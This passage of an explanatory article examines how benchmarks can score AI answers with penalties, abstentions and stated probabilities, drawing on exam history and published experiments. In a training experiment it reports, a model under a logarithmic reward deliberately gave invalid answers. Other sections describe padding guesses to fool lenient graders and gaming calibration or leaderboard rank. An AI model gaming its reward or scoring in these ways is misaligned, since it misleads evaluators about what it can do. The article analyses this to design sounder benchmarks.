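The same paper tests an older alternative that gives credit for partial knowledge. The system lists the options it believes are wrong, earns 1/(N − 1) for each one it correctly excludes and loses 1 if it excludes the right answer. Excluding an option at random is again worth 0 on average. With five options, a system that can rule out two for certain gets 0.5 points, whereas guessing among the other three would earn it 0.17 on average. This gives it less reason to guess when it has only partly solved the problem.

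### The American Mathematics Competitions

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) uses a slightly stricter rule in the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two contests for high school students, each with 25 five-option questions. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. AoPS Wiki's *2025 AMC 12A Problems* gives these values in the contest instructions, and the tutoring company Physics Wallah lists them for the 2026–27 contests. The official page, MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, lists the November 2026 dates but not the point values.

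The threshold is 1.5 / 6 = 25%, so a student's best choice depends on how many options she can rule out.

| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Expected points from answering | Points for a blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Relative to leaving the question blank, a blind guess loses 0.3 points on average, a guess after eliminating one option breaks even, and a guess after eliminating two gains 0.5 points. If scores are rescaled so that a correct answer is worth 1 more than a blank, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/3, compared with 1/4 under the classical correction.

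The organisers have changed the threshold over time. According to Art of Problem Solving, a blank on the AMC 12 was worth 2 points before 2002 and 2.5 points from 2002 to 2006. At 2.5 points the threshold was 42%, so a student had to rule out three options before a guess was worthwhile. Even 42% is low compared with the 75% or 90% that researchers use for language models. Today's AMC rule would still reward AI systems for submitting answers that were probably wrong by the systems' own estimates.

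### Telling the system how the scoring works

A question has an open rubric if it states how the benchmark scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Human contests routinely use open rubrics. The booklet for the *2015 AMC 12 A* (2015) prints the point values in its fourth instruction, before the first problem. For language models, Kalai's team states the threshold and the credit for abstaining in a line added to each question.

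Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its answer being correct. With a penalty of 1, answering has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is −0.6, so it should abstain. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, the model receives the same text in both cases and has no basis for acting differently, so it will choose badly in one of them even if its confidence is well calibrated. Its score then depends partly on whether its developers happened to train it for the confidence threshold implied by the benchmark's penalty.

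Training has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that methods with a fixed penalty train the model to a single level of risk tolerance, which it can't adjust later for different users.

A penalty that the prompt doesn't state can still influence developers, because they choose which model to release. Kalai's team tested a check that has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, with no mention of scoring in the prompt, the check lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have left it out. When the team marked the same responses with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. With the penalty stated in the prompt, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

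Stating the scoring rule helps most when wrong answers carry no penalty. The prompt then tells the model never to abstain, so the team instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. With open rubrics, a developer therefore no longer had to give up accuracy to gain reliability. Checking answers against each other may work differently on mathematics, where a model can make the same mistake twice.

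Keeping the rule secret can also make sense. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It uses a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but doesn't announce it because the aim is to measure how the products behave as shipped. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a secret rule suits a test of a product's default behaviour. But a benchmark that compares mathematical ability should state the rule, because otherwise its scores depend both on what a system can solve and on how serious its developers assumed errors would be.

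An open rubric also has to define what counts as an abstention. Terven and colleagues accept only the exact reply "IDK" and count empty or cut-off responses as errors. Moon's main grader is a language model that classifies replies by their content, while a second rule looks for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model at a threshold of 75%, switching between these rules changed the score by 0.27 points per question. Long mathematics problems often produce unclear cases, because a system may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. The rubric should specify whether that counts as an abstention or an error, and whether "probably 16, but I have no proof" counts as an answer.

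### Which mathematics leaderboards use a penalty

As of December 2026, no prominent leaderboard for final answers in mathematics seems to deduct points for wrong ones. Balunovic and colleagues report plain accuracy on MathArena, and FrontierMath doesn't penalize wrong answers either. First Proof does have negative scores, but its human graders read whole proofs.

The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a newer benchmark, SOOHAK, which has 340 graduate and research-level problems and a separate set of 99 problems with deliberate flaws, such as contradictions. A system does well on the second set by declining to answer. This skill is useful, but it differs from abstaining on a sound problem that is too hard, because a system could learn to spot contradictions and still guess whenever it gets stuck.

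### When the answer key or the grader is wrong

So far the formulas assume perfect grading. With an imperfect grader, an answer passes with probability p × s + (1 − p) × f, where s and f are again the rates at which the grader accepts correct and wrong answers. Answering pays when this probability is above t. Solving for p gives

p > (t − f) / (s − f),

provided that the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

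Wrong answer keys do the most damage. If the key is wrong on 20% of questions and never matches a system's mistakes, s is 0.8 and f is 0. With t = 90%, p would have to be above 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which is impossible. Even a system that knew every answer would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 per question, so it should abstain on the whole test. The table shows how sure a system has to be for other error rates, assuming it can't tell which keys are wrong.

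| Share of questions with a wrong key | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5% | 53% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| 20% | 63% | 94% | answering never pays |

When f = 0, a perfect solver scores zero if the penalty L equals s / (1 − s), where s is the share of stored answers that are correct. This penalty is 19 if 5% of the stored answers are wrong and 4 if 20% are wrong. Epoch AI's second version of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. If all of those problems had wrong stored answers, any penalty above about 1.4 would have given a perfect solver a negative score.

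Wrong answer keys distort scores well before that point. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the penalty is 9, a perfect solver scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 instead of 1. A system that has no information about the errors will keep answering and lose the points.

Strict checking programs also lower s. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes a leaderboard that required models to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Some models introduced their answers in other words, and the program marked those answers wrong even when they were right. A model loses one point for each of these errors under accuracy scoring, and ten points when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9.

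In Moon's study, which used general-knowledge questions, a language model grader agreed with human-reviewed labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, while a text-matching program agreed on 83.8%. These figures include decisions about what counts as an abstention, so they aren't direct estimates of s, but a gap that large would matter a lot when wrong answers are penalized.

Lenient grading lowers the real threshold for answering. If a grader accepts every correct answer and also 20% of wrong ones, a 75% threshold falls to (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 69%. If the share of wrong answers accepted, f, is higher than the stated threshold, t, even an answer that is certain to be wrong has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language model graders sometimes accept long incorrect responses to mathematics problems, so padding a guess might raise its expected score.

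An accurate checker changes the effective threshold only slightly. Luong's team measured that the IMO-Bench checker accepts 98.5% of correct answers and 0.4% of wrong ones, which would raise a stated threshold of 90% to about 91%. But a designer should keep the penalty small until experts have reviewed the answer key.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Any value of L can look arbitrary, including the penalty of 0 that plain accuracy uses, which is hard to defend when someone has to check the answers by hand. Kalai's team notes that the recent "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a penalty of 1, and that the resulting 50% threshold won't suit every use.

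One way to choose the penalty L is to estimate what answers are worth to the people who use them. Suppose a correct answer saves a mathematician ten hours, a wrong one wastes thirty hours before she finds the mistake, and an abstention does neither. Dividing by ten gives scores of 1, −3 and 0, so L is 3 and the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. If she can test an answer numerically in six minutes, a wrong one wastes only 0.1 hours, so L is 0.01 and the threshold is about 1%.

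These estimates are rough and differ between users, so no single value is correct. An open rubric helps because every system sees the same number, and a system that judges its own answers well can adjust to the designer's threshold. A second run with a different penalty will show whether the ranking depends on the choice.

### Penalties and cautious test-takers

Two students who know the same amount can get different scores because one is more willing to take risks. A student told The Black and White, a school newspaper, that she always left AP questions blank when she didn't know the answer. Under the old rule, this didn't change her expected score on questions where she had no idea. But if she could exclude two of five options, each blank lowered her expected score by 1/6 of a point, so with thirty such blanks she would have expected to score 5 points less than if she had guessed.

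The College Board, which runs both exams, dropped the AP deduction from May 2011 and announced in 2014 that it would drop the SAT's quarter-point deduction too. The reasons it gave were mostly administrative, rather than about protecting cautious students. In the AP notice, which Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced* reproduces, the College Board said that research supports both scoring methods and that the change makes it easier to produce exam versions of comparable difficulty. For the SAT, it called the new rule a "simpler, more transparent model". Education Week (2014) described the move as a way of taking some of the strategy out of the test, which is closer to a concern about cautious students.

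Dropping the penalty doesn't in itself help a student who keeps leaving blanks. If she can exclude two of five options, she now gives up an average of 1/3 of a point by not answering, twice as much as with the penalty. The new rule helps her because it comes with clear advice to answer every question. In *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, published in Chance, a former employee of the company that produced the test expected the change to have only a small effect.

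The objection is weaker for AI systems. *Check The Scoreboard* argues that language models don't suffer from test anxiety, which is one reason educators hesitate to use penalties. Users will also notice when a model is too cautious, so a benchmark has good reason to measure excessive caution. But a penalized score alone doesn't distinguish a weak solver from a strong one that abstains too readily. Evaluators can separate the two by also running the same questions with no penalty and an instruction to always give a best guess.

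### Gambling for first place

A system that maximises its expected score should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. But a developer may care more about topping the leaderboard than about the expected score, and guessing below the threshold can sometimes improve the chance of coming first.

Students face the same temptation. The MAA invites at least the top 5% of AMC 12 participants to the next round. Suppose a student has solved 15 questions and left 10 blank, which gives her 105 points, and she expects the cutoff to be 108. If she stops there, she will miss it. If she guesses blindly on two of the blanks, her expected score falls to 104.4, but she has a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of getting at least one right, which would bring her to at least 108.

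Suppose System A has 60 points on an AI leaderboard and a rival has 60.5. If the penalty is 1 and A gives one more answer that is 30% likely to be right, its expected score falls by 0.4 points, but it has a 30% chance of taking the lead. A larger penalty doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a developer who only wants first place doesn't care how far A falls if the guess fails. If the developer can enter ten versions that each guess on a different question, the chance that at least one takes the lead is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

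The organisers have better ways to deal with this than the penalty. They can limit the number of entries and treat scores half a point apart as a tie. Averaging several runs also helps if the guesses vary. With four runs and independent guesses, A would need to be right in all four for its average to pass 60.5, and the chance of that is 0.8%. But if A relies on the same unproved pattern every time, its four answers will be right or wrong together, and its chance is still 30%. In that case a larger set of problems protects better, because one lucky answer changes the score less.

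### When a guess is what the user wants

A mathematician looking for a formula may find a guess useful even if it is right only one time in ten, provided she can test each candidate on a computer in a few seconds. A threshold of 90% would train systems to withhold such guesses.

With an open rubric, a designer can set the penalty to 0 for this kind of task and tell the system to give its best guess. Kalai's team compares this to people, who guess more on exams than in everyday life. The same system can guess freely on one question and abstain when unsure on the next, as long as each prompt states the rule.

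Scoring only three outcomes loses some information, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If a system writes "I would guess 31, but I can't prove it", the grader has to count this either as an answer, which penalises a useful and honest reply when the guess is wrong, or as an abstention, which gives no credit when the guess is right. A benchmark could instead provide two fields, one for the scored answer and one for an optional, unscored conjecture. A system that abstained in the first field could still fill in the second without risking its score, and the organisers could publish the share of correct conjectures separately.

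## Asking for a probability and reporting results at several thresholds

When wrong answers are penalized, a system's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence was above or below one threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a system that answers may have been 76% sure or certain, and a system that abstains may have had a candidate answer that was 70% likely to be right or no candidate at all.

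A benchmark can collect more information by asking for each answer together with the probability that it is correct. Users who need different thresholds can then apply their own to the same set of answers. A system that would otherwise reply "I would guess 31, but I can't prove it" can submit 31 with a probability of, say, 10%.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a system states the probability q, and let y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Two scores are in common use, and for both of them lower is better:

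- The Brier score is (q − y)², the squared error of the stated probability.
- The logarithmic score is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

A scoring rule is proper if a system that believes its answer is correct with probability p gets the best expected score by stating q = p. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

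The system can't change the second term by choosing q, and the first term is zero only when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test, such as the absolute difference between q and y. Under that score, a system that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%, so it does better by overstating its confidence.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it treats confident mistakes much more harshly.

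| Stated probability of a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, one wrong answer stated at 100% makes the average over the whole test infinite. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the example of a solar flare forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency, which has an infinite average logarithmic score even though it beats a forecast from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193 (lower is better). They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the logarithmic rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable. Language models often state a probability of 100%, so a benchmark that uses the logarithmic score should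 at least cap stated probabilities at about 99%.

### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

Proper scores and penalties are closely related. Under the penalty rule for a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). Multiplying every score by 2(1 − t) makes a correct answer worth 2(1 − t) and a wrong answer worth −2t, while an abstention still earns 0. An ideal system would give every correct answer and withhold every wrong one. A real system scores 2(1 − t) less than this ideal when it withholds a correct answer and 2t less when it gives a wrong one.

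Now suppose that the system answers whenever q is above t, and average its loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If its answer is wrong, it loses points at every threshold below q:

∫₀^q 2t dt = q².

If its answer is correct, it loses points at every threshold above q:

∫_q^1 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)².

These are the two values of the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the same derivation for weather forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that practically every proper rule is a weighted average of these single-threshold scores, and that the rules differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score uses weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

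Each proper scoring rule weights the thresholds differently, so choosing a rule means deciding which users matter most. An evaluator can avoid this choice by plotting the average loss at every threshold. This plot is called a Murphy curve, and the area under it is the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that if one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster scores better under every proper rule. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better depends on the rule's weights.

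### Why calibration alone is a weak target

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It can be calibrated even if its probabilities don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so calibration alone may not give users what they want.

Suppose System C gets 30 of 100 problems right and gives a probability of 30% for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its probabilities which 30 answers to trust. System D also gets 30 right. It gives 90% on 20 problems and gets 18 of them right, and it gives 15% on the other 80 and gets 12 right.

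| | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Points if it answers only above 75%, with a penalty of 3 | 0 | 12 |

The Brier score separates the two because it also measures discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into three parts:

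score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both systems. Both systems also have zero miscalibration. Discrimination is zero for C and 0.09 for D, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

Something very like System C has occurred in practice. Moon tried to train a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to state better probabilities on general-knowledge questions. In two of three training runs, the trained model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score still improved by about 0.3, because the original model had claimed near-certainty almost every time. But when Moon kept only the answers with a stated probability above 75%, none remained, so the score was the same as for abstaining on every question. A better Brier score can come entirely from better calibration, so an evaluator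 should check discrimination separately.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark that asks for probabilities is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A language model then extracts the answer and the confidence and compares the answer with the stored one.

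The benchmark reports accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error. To compute this error, evaluators group answers with similar stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the gaps, average them (giving larger groups more weight) and take the square root. For example, a system might state 90% confidence on half its answers and get 50% of those right, then state 40% on the other half and get 20% right. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, so the error is √((1600 + 400)/2), or about 32 points.

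| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates the error for the older models. They accepted short-answer questions only if every model they tried, including GPT-4o and o1, got them wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions picked because it had failed them. This doesn't directly explain the 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out later and wasn't used to select the questions.

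Average confidence makes these calibration errors easier to interpret. In figures that Scale AI published in April 2025, o3 had an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 20%, and o4-mini had 77% and 18%. Their calibration errors were 34 and 57 points, close to the gap between each model's average confidence and its accuracy.

More recent models do better, but not uniformly. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two entries have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The leaderboard ranks by accuracy, so this difference doesn't affect their positions.

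If calibration error decided the ranking, developers could game it. A model with an accuracy of 46% that always stated 46% would have a calibration error far below the board's current lowest, 20. This is a concern for the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which ranks models by safety. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on this exam as one of the index's six tests.

The instructions for extracting answers also have the grader enter a confidence of 100% when a response doesn't state one. A model that writes only "I don't know" is therefore counted as giving a wrong answer with complete certainty, which is the worst possible result. Recording abstentions separately, or entering 0% for them, would avoid this.

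Errors in the answer key also make a solver look overconfident. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect solver that was always certain would have a calibration error of about 15 percentage points.

### Combining correctness with a probability score

Weather forecasters all predict the same weather, but an AI system that states a probability is predicting whether its own answer is right, so it can make the prediction easy by answering badly. If it gives an obviously wrong answer to every question and states a probability of 0%, it gets a perfect Brier score, a perfect logarithmic score and no calibration error.

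The obvious remedy is to add a point for each correct answer and subtract the squared error:

score = y − (q − y)².

Under honest reporting, the expected score is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected score, p², rises with p, so the system does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score when stated at its true probability, while answering "banana" at 0% earns nothing.

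The same remedy fails with the logarithmic score. Correctness minus the logarithmic score has the expected value

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 0.1 − 0.230 − 0.095, or about −0.23. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% scores 0, which is higher.

| Probability that the answer is correct | Expected score with squared error | Expected score with logarithm |
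| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the scoring rule uses the logarithm, the system can expect a higher score from deliberately giving a wrong answer whenever its best candidate is less than about 65% likely to be right. On a hard mathematics test, this could apply to most of the problems.

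Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove the general condition. Let a correct answer earn λ points, and let S(q, y) be a proper score for the stated probability, with lower values better. Under honest reporting, the expected total changes with p at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

If this rate is never negative, choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct never lowers the expected score. This requires λ to be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point per correct answer is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite number of points is enough. If a benchmark limits stated probabilities to between 1% and 99%, the difference is at most ln 99, so about 4.6 points per correct answer would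 be enough.

The squared-error version equals the rescaled penalty score from earlier in this section, averaged over all values of t, for a system that answers whenever its stated probability is above t. A wrong guess loses very little if the system honestly reports a low probability. For example, if a system submits 31 with a probability of 10%, it earns 0.19 if the answer is right and loses 0.01 if it is wrong. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 or loses 1, so with a 10% chance of being right it loses 0.8 on average.

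The score gives little reward for progress on very hard problems. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected score, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Each improvement would add 0.1 to expected accuracy. A designer who cares about answers that are unlikely to be correct can raise λ, which increases the reward for each correct answer and keeps honesty optimal.

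### Training models with the combined score

Damani and colleagues used correctness minus squared error as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and compared it with the same model trained only on correctness. The table averages results over three mathematics test sets. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

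| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same, after a warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The combined reward cut the calibration error by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy. The second and third rows have the same calibration error but quite different discrimination, so reporting only calibration error would hide the advantage of using a second model. However, the second model is the same size as the first, and it also has to be trained and run.

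The warm-up used 500 sample analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. It closed the gap on mathematics, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only on correctness. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The team also tested the prediction that a model would deliberately give wrong answers. In a simple task, a model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. It could also submit an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. With the squared-error reward, it kept predicting outcomes and got 34.4% right.

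The logarithmic reward did no such damage on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with squared error. A flawed reward doesn't always produce the behaviour it favours, perhaps because the model never produces it during training. When the team rewarded calibration alone and applied the reward to the whole response, accuracy collapsed on HotpotQA too, falling to 0 with perfect calibration.

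Other researchers have since built on the combined reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from it to train models to reason about several possible answers at once, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

A single probability doesn't show what the system believes about the alternatives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses the probability a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". If c is the probability on the correct option, w the total on the wrong options and k the probability on "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

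(c − w)(1 − k).

The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong options to 1 for complete confidence in the right one, with 0 for full abstention. Burns compares two models that both put 40% on the correct option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Both would get the same accuracy score, since the correct option has the largest single share in each case.

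Weights on c and w set the threshold for answering. With equal weights it is 50%, and a weight of 3 on wrong options moves it to 75%. (The formal definition doesn't allow the weight on wrong options to be the larger one, but Burns uses this setting anyway.)

Burns tested six small models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, science and common sense. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The highest average score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

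DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, so a model that maximised it would not report its actual probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to option A and 40% to option B. If it reports those numbers, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts 100% on A, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, the best strategy with equal weights is to put everything on the most likely option if its probability is above 50%, and everything on "I don't know" otherwise. An ordinary penalty of 1 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. DCS therefore adds detail about models only until developers start to optimise for it.

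Burns argues that calibrated probabilities are the wrong goal for questions with a fixed answer, because there is no frequency to report. No single question has a frequency, but a user can still check whether a system is right on 70% of the questions where it states 70%. Damani and colleagues argue that a system with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain about a settled fact.

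There is also a practical obstacle in mathematics, because a short-answer question has no list of options to spread probability over, and users of commercial models often can't see the probabilities those models assign to their outputs.

### A report for two systems

A benchmark that collects probabilities can report results at several thresholds from one run. Suppose Systems E and F each answer 100 problems and state the probability that each answer is correct.

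| Stated probability | System E: answers (correct) | System F: answers (correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80 (60) | 40 (38) |
| 80% | none | 10 (8) |
| 60% | 20 (8) | 10 (6) |
| 20% | none | 40 (8) |
| Total | 100 (68) | 100 (60) |

E solves more problems but is overconfident, while F's probabilities are exactly right. The evaluator counts an answer if its stated probability is above t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. In the next table, the figure after ± is one standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a score. Always abstaining would score 0 at every threshold.

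| Threshold t | E: coverage | E: precision | E: score | F: coverage | F: precision | F: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 68% | 68 ± 5 | 100% | 60% | 60 ± 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 68% | 36 ± 9 | 60% | 87% | 44 ± 6 |
| 75% | 80% | 75% | 0 ± 15 | 50% | 92% | 34 ± 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | −120 ± 39 | 40% | 95% | 20 ± 14 |

E leads at every threshold below 40%, and F leads above it. E is the better choice for a user who can easily check answers, and F is better otherwise. At t = 75%, E does no better than a system that never answers, and at 90% it does far worse.

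A leaderboard that needs a single number can use correctness minus squared error, which gives F 47.7 points and E 44.2. The Brier score alone gives 0.12 for F and 0.24 for E, which makes the gap look much larger because it gives E no credit for solving eight more problems.

Applying thresholds afterwards takes little computation and, as Moon notes, guarantees that coverage never rises as t rises. But it tests the stated probabilities, not whether the system would decline to answer when told about a penalty. To measure that, the evaluator has to state each threshold in the prompt and run the questions again. For this kind of test, Moon recommends reporting how often a system abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

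### Sampling error

Penalties make scores noisier. If a system answers everything, each question earns 1 point for a right answer or −L for a wrong one. This equals (1 + L)y − L, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the standard error of the score is 1 + L times that of accuracy. With 100 problems and 70% accuracy, the standard error of accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. With L = 3, the standard error of the score is four times as large, and the score is −20 ± 18 points per 100 problems. Reducing the standard error to 4.6 points on the same scale would take 1,600 problems.

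Comparisons between two such systems remain just as reliable, because the penalty also multiplies the gap between them by four. Comparisons are less reliable for systems that abstain, because their scores can depend on a few errors. At t = 90%, F made two errors in 40 answers and scored 38 − 18 = 20. With four errors, it would have scored 36 − 36 = 0.

For a system that abstains on some questions, the standard error of the total over n questions is

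√(C + W × L² − T²/n),

where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and T the total score. For F at t = 75%, this is √(46 + 4 × 9 − 34²/100), or about 8.4.

If the two systems' results were independent, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(a² + b²), where a and b are the systems' own standard errors. E's lead of 8 points at t = 0 has a standard error of about 7, and F's lead of 8 at t = 50% has one of about 11, so either lead could easily be due to chance. F's lead of 34 at 75% is just under two standard errors, and its lead of 140 at 90% is more than three. Because both systems were tested on the same problems, an evaluator can get a more accurate standard error by subtracting their scores on each problem and calculating it from those differences. It will usually be smaller, since systems tend to fail on the same hard problems.

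Scale Labs accounts for sampling error when it ranks models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% interval lies entirely above its own. With 2,500 questions, the intervals are about ±2 points, so models with accuracies of 46.5% and 44.3% tie. With 100 problems, they would be about ±10 points, and many more models would tie.

The choice between a penalty and an abstention credit also affects how large the difference between two methods looks. In one of Moon's comparisons at t = 90%, one method beat another by 0.063 per question with the penalty but by only 0.006 with the abstention credit. An evaluator who plots several thresholds on one chart should multiply each penalized score by 1 − t so that the highest threshold doesn't dominate.

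Standard errors also depend on what counts as a separate problem. If a benchmark has 25 problems with four variants each, a system that misunderstands one problem may fail all four variants. Treating the variants as 100 independent questions could then make the standard error as little as half its correct size. The evaluator should average the scores within each family and then compute the standard error from the 25 averages.

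## Whether models abstain when wrong answers cost points

Several groups have stated a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt to see whether models then abstain. Frontier models from 2025 abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. In smaller models, changing the wording mattered far more than the size of the penalty. Most of these experiments used factual questions, and those that used mathematics had fairly easy problems or small models.

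### Four frontier models on factual questions

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. A typical question is which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They gave the models each question alone and also with a stated threshold of 0, 50%, 75% or 90%.

The models behaved differently when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question and GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also gave the matching 50% threshold, they scored 0.22 and 0.18. Raising the threshold led to more abstentions in all cases but one.

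At the 75% and 90% thresholds, however, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. Because a score is negative only if precision is below the threshold, more than a quarter of the answers each model gave at 75% were wrong, as were more than a tenth of those it gave at 90%.

The team also tried the consistency check on all four models, having each model abstain if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results without a stated rule, calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

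| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
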